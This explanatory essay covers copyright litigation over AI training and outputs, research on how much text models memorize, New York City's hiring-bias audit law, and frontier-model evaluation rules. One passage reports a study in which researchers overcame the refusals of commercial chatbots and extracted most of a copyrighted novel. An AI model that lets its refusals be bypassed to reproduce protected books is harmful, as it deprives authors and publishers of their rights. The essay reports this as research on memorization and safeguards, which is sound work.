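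Developers agree to take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright, and to ban infringing uses in their terms of service. The chapter doesn't prescribe a technique or a limit on the number of words copied, so a developer who wants a threshold has to choose one. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

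### Is the model itself a copy?

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the outputs infringed copyright. It also held that the lyrics memorized in the model's weights were a reproduction, even though they were spread across billions of numbers, because users could get them back out.

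OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while preparing training data, but not a model that retains whole lyrics. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what the chatbot wrote. The case was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), which also reported that GEMA had won a case in the same court against Suno, a music generator company. The court ruled that Suno may no longer copy certain songs or train on them without permission. That case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", and the judgment isn't final either.

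A week before the OpenAI judgment, London's High Court had ruled very differently on an image generator, holding in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they didn't store any of Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the generator's outputs, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Blocking outputs was therefore useful to a developer in London, where the weights were lawful anyway, but it would have dealt with only half of GEMA's claim in Munich.

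A filter might also have made memorization harder to prove, because GEMA used ChatGPT's answers as evidence of it. But the lyrics would still have been in the weights, so a developer who relied on the filter would be counting on nobody finding them.

### American rulings on fair use

American judges have mostly considered whether training is fair use. In June 2025, two judges in the same federal district in California ruled on this within two days of each other.

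In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for training on their books. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He assumed for the sake of argument that the model had memorized the authors' books, but this didn't help them because they didn't claim that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over pirated copies.

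In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models. An expert who tried to make Llama recite their books got no more than 50 words from any of them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. He found that its use was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. The authors therefore needed to win decisively on harm to their market, and they had no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

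Chhabria nevertheless thought many developers would lose such cases if the plaintiffs brought better evidence. His main concern was market dilution, in which a model helps people produce so many competing works that human authors sell fewer books, even if none of the works copies anyone. He doubted this would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but thought it might stop the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. Chhabria found the comparison unconvincing, because teaching children doesn't let one person produce countless books with hardly any effort.

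*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shows that a developer can lose a copyright case even if its product never shows users the protected text. Ross built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters writes for court decisions. The tool showed users passages from the decisions themselves, not the headnotes, so an output filter would have had nothing to block. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. The court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross also competed directly with the company whose work it had used. A chatbot developer may be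 able to distinguish itself on both grounds.

Larger cases are still undecided. Authors and newspapers, including the *New York Times*, are suing OpenAI in Manhattan, and in September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

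In California, music publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training on them and in Claude's outputs. Anthropic replies that training is fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). A similar argument about users failed for OpenAI in Munich. The judge in the California case has suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, but at a later hearing she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. A filter that looks for exact matches would miss most mash-ups, even if they turn out to be unlawful.

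### When an answer replaces an article

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, complains that Google's chatbot, Gemini, retrieved its articles from the web and used them to answer questions. The company relies on a right that EU law gives to press publishers, which is separate from copyright.

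On 3 November 2026 one of the Court's advocates general, whose advice doesn't bind the judges, published his view of the case. He thinks a chatbot can infringe the publisher's right by getting round a paywall or a block on bots, or by following an article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer need the original. Anyone may still repeat facts, but paraphrasing isn't a defence in itself, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

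The publisher's example probably fails this test. Its article reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Gemini copied very little, but a reader who believed the answer might still have skipped the website, which depends on advertising.

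The advocate general also thinks EU law generally permits training on protected works under the text and data mining exception. Developers must respect opt-outs and must not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains. But he advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he calls some of his views on such hypothetical matters provisional. If the judges follow his advice, this case won't settle whether a model's weights can be a copy.

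Suppose a developer had a perfect filter that blocked every verbatim match with a protected work. It would help in some of these cases and not in others:

| Case | What the dispute turned on | Would the filter be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Lyrics in the outputs and in the weights | For verbatim outputs, but not for the weights |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training, and how the company obtained books | It helped with the training claim, but not with the pirated library |
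| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Harm to the market for the authors' books | Not if authors can prove market dilution |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Training a competing product | No |
| *Like Company v Google* (adviser's opinion) | Answers that replace an article, or that bypass a paywall | No |

### How much text models reproduce

Researchers have measured memorization most thoroughly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of them on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

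For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀

Even if a model gives each correct token a 90 percent chance, it completes the whole passage only about 0.5 percent of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model's chance of completing it was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. A model rarely reaches that level on distinctive text it hasn't memorized.

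Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. This is consistent with the finding in *Kadrey* that Llama produced at most 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, because memorization varies so much between books. That variation makes a group lawsuit on behalf of all authors harder to justify, since one member may have a strong claim about copies in the weights while another has none. Developers often report an average extraction rate, which doesn't show whether a particular author's book was memorized.

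Cooper and colleagues warn that their threshold is scientific and that the law may need a different one. If someone has to enter a prompt a thousand times to get one copy of a passage, few readers will bother. But if 100,000 people each entered it once, the model would produce about 100 copies.

Commercial chatbots also have refusals and filters, which the open-weight tests left out. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 on eleven books still in copyright. They counted only long, nearly verbatim stretches of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 responded to plain requests and reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 percent of the first Harry Potter book, respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers overcame the refusals, they recovered 95.8 percent of the book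 from Claude and 4 percent from GPT-4.1.

Those are the best results for each system on a book that models memorize unusually well. Most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, though 10 percent of the first Harry Potter book is about 7,700 words, far more than a short quotation. The study used different settings for each system, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are also more than a year old. The study shows that safeguards can differ greatly between products on sale at the same time, even though all their developers had reason to fear lawsuits.

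The results for plain requests matter most to a court that asks how easily users can get the text, as the Munich court did. They are weaker evidence about lost sales, because someone who wants to read Harry Potter can buy a complete and accurate copy for a few dollars instead of repeatedly asking a chatbot to continue.

### Five words or thirty-seven

All these figures depend on how long a match must be to count. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that specially adapted versions of three models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. After people considering lawsuits asked whether they could cite this figure, Cooper (2026) disputed it in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

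The team behind the disputed paper divided each book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words and had a language model summarise each one. They gave the summary to the model under test and asked it to write the passage, 100 times for every excerpt. A word in the book counted as covered if any of the outputs included it in a matching run of at least five words. The following invented example uses a single sentence:

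| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Book | She left the letter on the kitchen table and went out to find the dog. |
| Summary | She leaves a letter in the kitchen, on the table, then looks for the dog. |
| First output | Before breakfast she put **the letter on the kitchen table and** forgot it. |
| Second output | He took his coat **and went out to find the dog**. |

Each output shares a run of seven words with the book. Together the runs cover 13 of the sentence's 15 words, or 87 percent, although neither output resembles a copy of it. The summary had also supplied the letter, the kitchen, the table and the dog. The team discarded matching runs of five or more words that appeared in the summary, but that wouldn't remove anything here, because the summary arranges the words differently.

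Short matches can easily be coincidences. Suppose a model that has never seen a particular book guesses each next word correctly 40 percent of the time. It will get five words in a row about 1 percent of the time, so over 100 attempts it has roughly a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once. For 37 words in a row, that chance is less than one in a trillion. Researchers who study extraction therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

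Cooper also found that 24 of the paper's 243 results reported 20 to 51 percent coverage, although no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. The team didn't do the usual check for false matches, which is to run the same test on books published after the model's training, since it can't have memorized them. They did test a version of GPT-4o they had adapted using artificial stories instead of real novels, and treated the result as close to zero, but its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4 percent.

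The models may still have memorized a lot, despite this criticism. Some outputs matched a book for hundreds of words in a row, which is strong evidence of memorization, and Cooper thinks adapted models could plausibly reveal much more. Cooper isn't a neutral judge of the longer minimum, having helped write several studies that use it, but the missing control is a serious problem regardless.

The paper's suggestion that such outputs could replace the original book is weaker still. The matching fragments were scattered through other text, and only someone with the book could pick them out and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the tests on GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or around $140 per book.

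### Why 37 words is a poor compliance line

Researchers chose 37 words in a row as the threshold for verbatim copying to rule out coincidence. A match of that length is good evidence that the model memorized a passage, but it has no particular bearing on whether the passage infringes copyright. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model is safe just because it never outputs 37 words in a row from a protected work.

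Copies shorter than the limit can infringe. William Carlos Williams's poem "This Is Just To Say" has 28 words, so a model could recite all of it and stay below the limit. Errors can also hide a copy. If a model gets one word wrong in every 30, it never outputs 37 correct words in a row, though it reproduces 97 percent of the book. Researchers can detect such copies by counting nearly verbatim text, as Ahmed and colleagues did, but a filter that looks only for exact matches would let the whole book through.

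Copying more than 37 words can be lawful, for instance when a reviewer quotes a paragraph to criticise it or when copyright in the work has expired. A filter set at that length would therefore block some legitimate answers.

The share of a book that a model reproduces isn't a reliable guide either. In 1979 *The Nation* magazine published an article based on former president Gerald Ford's forthcoming memoir, including about 300 words, or 0.15 percent, of the roughly 200,000-word manuscript. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that this wasn't fair use, because the magazine had taken the most interesting passages before the book came out. *Time* had agreed to pay to print an extract first, and cancelled the deal.

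A developer can still use the 37-word minimum to find out what its model has memorized. To decide what to block, the developer would need shorter limits for poems and lyrics, tolerance for small errors, and a person to review doubtful cases.

### Harms without copied text

A paraphrase can infringe while sharing few phrases with the original. In 1998 an American appeals court ruled against the publisher of a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. All 643 questions drew on events the show's writers had invented, but only 41 included its dialogue. In an early ruling in October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss a claim about ChatGPT's outputs, which included a summary of *A Game of Thrones*, because a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar to the novels. A filter for verbatim text wouldn't have blocked that summary.

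Imitating an author's style usually doesn't infringe copyright, and models may now do it well enough to compete. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared short passages that human writers and AI models wrote in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Readers with professional training in writing strongly preferred the human passages to those from ordinary chatbots. But when the researchers trained a model further on one author's books, at a cost of about $81 per author, the same readers preferred the model's passages. This suggests that a publisher who wants something in a particular author's style may soon have a cheap alternative to paying that author. The passages were at most 450 words long, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can write a whole novel that people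 would buy.

AI-generated books could dilute a market without imitating any particular author. Suppose readers of a small genre spend €1 million a year on 1,000 novels, an average of €1,000 each. If people use AI to add another 1,000 novels and these attract 30 percent of that spending, the original novels' average earnings fall by 30 percent, to €700. A test that compares the new books with the old ones might still find no copied sentences.

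Authors may also object to developers using their work without paying. Alsup and Chhabria both held in 2025 that lost fees for AI training didn't count as harm to an author's market, since authors are entitled to those fees only if training requires permission. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief in the OpenAI case that a market for training licences already exists and that courts should consider harm to it. Anthropic's settlement doesn't resolve whether developers owe authors for training, because it compensated them for pirated copies. Alsup had held that the company could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. An author would earn nothing from this beyond the original sale, or nothing at all if the book was second-hand.

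### What copyright leaves free

Copyright has never protected authors from every kind of loss. A novelist who invents a new kind of detective story can't stop others from writing more of them, and a newspaper can't own the news it breaks. Authors benefit from this freedom too, because nearly all learned by reading other people's books. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that competition isn't infringement. A developer that treated every imitation of style as a harm to prevent would give established authors a right that legislators have refused them, and would harm readers and new writers.

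Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, adds that copyright still applies to a model's outputs even where the law lets developers train freely, so authors can still defend their interests after training. Meta funded the study. The argument applies to a novelist whose book a chatbot recites or paraphrases too closely, but not to one who loses readers to thousands of new novels that don't copy anyone's work.

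The reply is persuasive on facts, ideas and style. A developer who lets people write a detective story in the manner of Agatha Christie hasn't breached any duty under copyright law. The reply is weaker on market dilution, because lawmakers left style unprotected when an imitator had to spend months writing each book. They never considered a machine that could do it in minutes. That may be a good reason to change the law, but not necessarily copyright law. Szpunar observes that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. A levy on AI services, for example, could compensate writers without giving anyone a monopoly on a style.

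### What would settle the question

To find out whether anti-copying measures work, independent testers need access to the model with its output filter, to see what users can get, and without it, to see what the model has memorized. The unfiltered results matter if the Munich court's view prevails. The testers should use books published after the model was trained as a control, and report the longest match and the number of attempts for each book. They should also test poems, lyrics and lesser-known novels, because much of the existing evidence concerns a few famous books.

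Extraction tests can't show whether chatbots' answers replace book sales, but an experiment could. A chatbot company and a group of publishers could choose 2,000 titles and block detailed summaries of a random half for six months. If the blocked titles sold noticeably better than the rest, the summaries had been costing authors money. If sales were about the same, authors would have less reason to worry about summaries, at least for the kinds of book in the trial.

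Market dilution is harder to test because AI-written books compete with every title in a genre, leaving none unaffected for comparison. Researchers could compare genres where AI-written books have become common with similar ones where they haven't, and track individual authors' earnings before and after the books became common. They would need to study new and established writers separately, since Chhabria expected newcomers to suffer most. Online bookshops have the sales figures, and some already ask publishers to declare whether AI wrote a book, but outside researchers would need access to both the figures and the declarations.

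## Do published bias audits reduce discrimination in hiring?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their hiring software tested for bias and to publish the results, but it sets no limit on how bad the results can be. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

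### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess applicants and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains the duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

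The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

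An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws. The council was relying on publicity to let applicants avoid employers with bad results and to give employers a reason to buy fairer software.

### The four-fifths rule

Most people who read an impact ratio compare it with 0.8, a threshold from guidelines on hiring tests that US federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice may disadvantage a group. The rule helped officials decide which employers to look at more closely. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few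 people.

Engineers had good reasons to adopt the rule as a pass mark. It takes four counts and a little division, it comes with an official threshold, and a script can recalculate it after every change to a model. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues turned it into a definition for machine learning, under which a dataset shows "disparate impact" if

Pr(selected | minority group) / Pr(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

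*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how popular fairness toolkits built in the four-fifths threshold. The toolkits left out the rule's qualifications about significance and small numbers.

Two invented employers show why those qualifications matter:

| Employer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
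| Large | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 0.82 | Passes |
| Small | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.67 | Fails |

To check whether chance could explain the large employer's gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Across both groups the employer selected 54.5 percent of applicants, so

z = (0.60 − 0.49) / √(0.545 · 0.455 · (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 4.9

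If the software treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear less than one time in a million. The employer passes, although 110 fewer people from group B got through.

The small employer had five places and two groups of five applicants. The most even split possible is three and two, so this employer would fail the rule whatever it did.

An employer can also pass by making the tool less strict. Suppose a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer lowers the cut-off so that 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women advance, the ratio rises to 0.88. The gap is still ten percentage points, and the tool now rejects women one and a half times as often as men. Recruiters will have to turn down many more people at the next stage, which the audit doesn't cover.

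### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio contains no information about how well anyone does the job, so it can't be used to tell a good test from a bad one. Software that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 and be useless to the employer. A strength test for firefighters might have a low ratio for women and still measure strength the job requires.

The required categories also leave out age and disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to race and sex could easily have missed that.

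The audits also leave out people who never applied. The city's guidance exempts software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. Suppose such software shows a job to 900 men and 100 women, and a tenth of each group applies. If the hiring tool then selects half of the applicants from each group, it has a perfect ratio of 1, and the employer has a shortlist of 45 men and 5 women.

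For scoring tools, a ratio based on the median can fail to show a gap among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

### What a court would ask

In American law, disparate impact is discrimination by a practice that treats everyone alike but disadvantages one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971. Watkins and colleagues explain why a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact.

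The person suing first needs statistical evidence, and the two sides can disagree about whom to compare. If Brooklyn's fire stations employ few women, the right comparison might be with women in Brooklyn or in the whole city. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a real business need, and the outcome may depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative would have worked. Judges weigh these questions case by case, much as Wachter and colleagues found in EU equality law.

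The large employer in the table could therefore lose in court despite passing the four-fifths rule, and a case against the small one would probably fail. A developer who tunes a model until every ratio exceeds 0.8 has met a target that a court may barely consider.

### How many employers publish

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for bias audits from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites.

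| Employers | Checked | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

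Employers with bad results also have a financial reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for one violation a day all year is $547,500, while publishing a low ratio could help start a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. This is informed opinion rather than a measured rate, because auditors see only the companies that hire them. By contrast, in the published audits that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8.

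### What the published audits show

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review so far. The team, which includes two American Civil Liberties Union employees, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

In this larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier figure of nine in 386 is a share of ratios, not audits, so both figures can be right. An audit can contain 20 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2 percent chance of being below 0.8, about a third of such audits would include at least one low ratio. The later collection was also broader. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

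Missing information makes even the good results hard to trust. In 83 percent of audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the city doesn't let auditors estimate it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x other applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

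s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 100 of 200 Hispanic applicants, the same rate as for the most-selected group, so the published ratio is 1. If another 100 applicants didn't state their ethnicity and all of them were Hispanic, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33, depending on how many of them were selected. By this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but only under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question. When the team instead assumed that these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure was 28 percent.

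Employers with too few records may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. About 16 percent of the audit reports relied on such data. In at least one, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit was purely symbolic compliance and measured nothing about the tool.

An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of real data from other companies' applicants, and later audits can pool several employers' records. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access a system and what evidence to collect. A careless audit can therefore still be valid under the rules.

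### Weak enforcement

The city mostly waits for complaints. It received two in the two years to June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know about, and the complaints they do make may not get through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the New York State Comptroller's office tested the city's complaints line, 75 percent of its calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

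The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as auditor independence and data quality. Companies that had not published audits got less scrutiny.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. The city may now be changing course. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a bigger budget and a research division.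 It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Federal policy, Colorado and Illinois

Local Law 144 leaves punishing discrimination to other laws, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the most relevant one. In April 2024, the Justice Department and other agencies promised to act, declaring in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing laws applied to automated systems. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' discrimination complaints, told its staff to close those that rested on disparate impact. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991, so an executive order can't repeal it and workers can still sue. But they now have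 to find a lawyer and pay for statistical experts without the commission's help.

Colorado originally planned to require much more than New York. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those that completed steps such as an impact assessment would have been presumed to have taken that care. The act never took effect. Colorado replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls narrower in *A view from DC*, applies from 1 January 2027.

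PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focused more on real-world outcomes than on the technology. One of the law's main safeguards is human review of automated decisions. A reviewer can correct one applicant's rejection but may not notice a pattern across thousands, which an impact ratio is good at revealing. Enforcement may also be light at first, because Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least another year to comply.

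Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). But the ban doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios, so a rejected applicant who suspects bias may have no figures to support a claim.

### The case for publishing anyway

Defenders of bias audits can answer that publication is a first step. A rejected applicant usually can't find out how software treated everyone else, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give a lawyer reason to ask for the full records. But the more an audit helps people sue, the more reason an employer has to hide it. Lawmakers could protect employers who publish from lawsuits over the results, though applicants would then lose much of the benefit. Lawsuits can also begin without an audit. Derek Mobley, who says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him, sued the company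 in February 2023, before the city began enforcing its law. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too.

More evidence supports the argument that publication leads to better rules. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the missing data and random scores only because some employers had posted their audits. They recommend that employers register an audit before using a tool, that the city publish all audits in one place, and that auditors measure gaps at the cut-offs employers actually use.

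Audits may also change what companies do in private. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure what their software does. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That reduces bias from software, but human recruiters discriminate too, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

Britain's pay reporting rules suggest that publication can work even when the law doesn't require a particular result. Since 2018, employers with at least 250 staff have had to report the gap between men's and women's pay on a government website. Jack Blundell, in *Wage Responses to Gender Pay Gap Reporting Requirements* (2021), estimated that the requirement narrowed the gap by 1.6 percentage points, mainly because men earned less than they otherwise would have. British employers can't avoid the duty by saying that they give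 a piece of software little weight, and anyone can see who hasn't reported. New York's law lacks both features, so its poor record is weak evidence against publication in general.

### How the city could find out

Nobody has measured whether Local Law 144 changed who gets hired. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect hiring, but only for the city's own workforce.

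Researchers often measure discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers could test an audit law by comparing this gap in a city with the law and a city without it, before and after the law took effect. If the law halved the gap, they would need over 800,000 applications to detect the change reliably, by a simple calculation. It is also too late to collect the "before" figures in New York, where an audit law is already in effect.

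Real applicants are a better source of data because there are so many of them. The city could require every large employer, whether or not it uses hiring software, to report confidentially how many people from each group applied, passed each stage and got the job. It could then choose half of these employers at random to publish their figures for the first two years. Employers would need to ask applicants about age and disability as well as race and sex, and to record how new staff performed.

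Publishing bias audits would have reduced discrimination if gaps in final hiring narrowed more at employers that published them than at those that didn't, and the new staff did the job equally well. If only the software's impact ratios improved while the same people got the jobs, employers would have learned to pass the audit without reducing discrimination.

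## Do documented evaluations make frontier models safer?

New York City requires employers to test their hiring software and publish the results, but it doesn't require the software to pass. The new rules for frontier models mostly work the same way, even though their drafters were concerned about engineered diseases and attacks on power grids.

A law can require a developer to test a model, to record the test, or to release the model only if the result meets a threshold. It can require a test without requiring the developer to share the result, and a developer can keep careful records of a test that no law requires. Only a threshold directly stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Testing and recording work indirectly, by giving the developer, its customers or a regulator a reason to act.

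### Testing, recording and passing

| Instrument | Test | Record | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Required, for the regulator | No fixed bar, but developers must reduce systemic risks |
| EU code of practice | Required, usually with outside evaluators | A report to the regulator before release | The developer's own limit on acceptable risk |
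| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework describes | A published summary before release | Whatever the framework sets |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, but no particular test | An announced roadmap for safety controls | The company's own minimum standards |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These developers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, try to make it misbehave, and document the results. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

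A developer who signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice writes a framework that defines levels of risk and specifies in advance which are acceptable. Before releasing a model, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report that describes the tests and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk exceeds the developer's own limit, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead. Completing these steps does not give the developer a presumption of conformity.

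California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed those risks and what they found. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, so hiding a bad result could break the law, although a bad result is not itself a violation.

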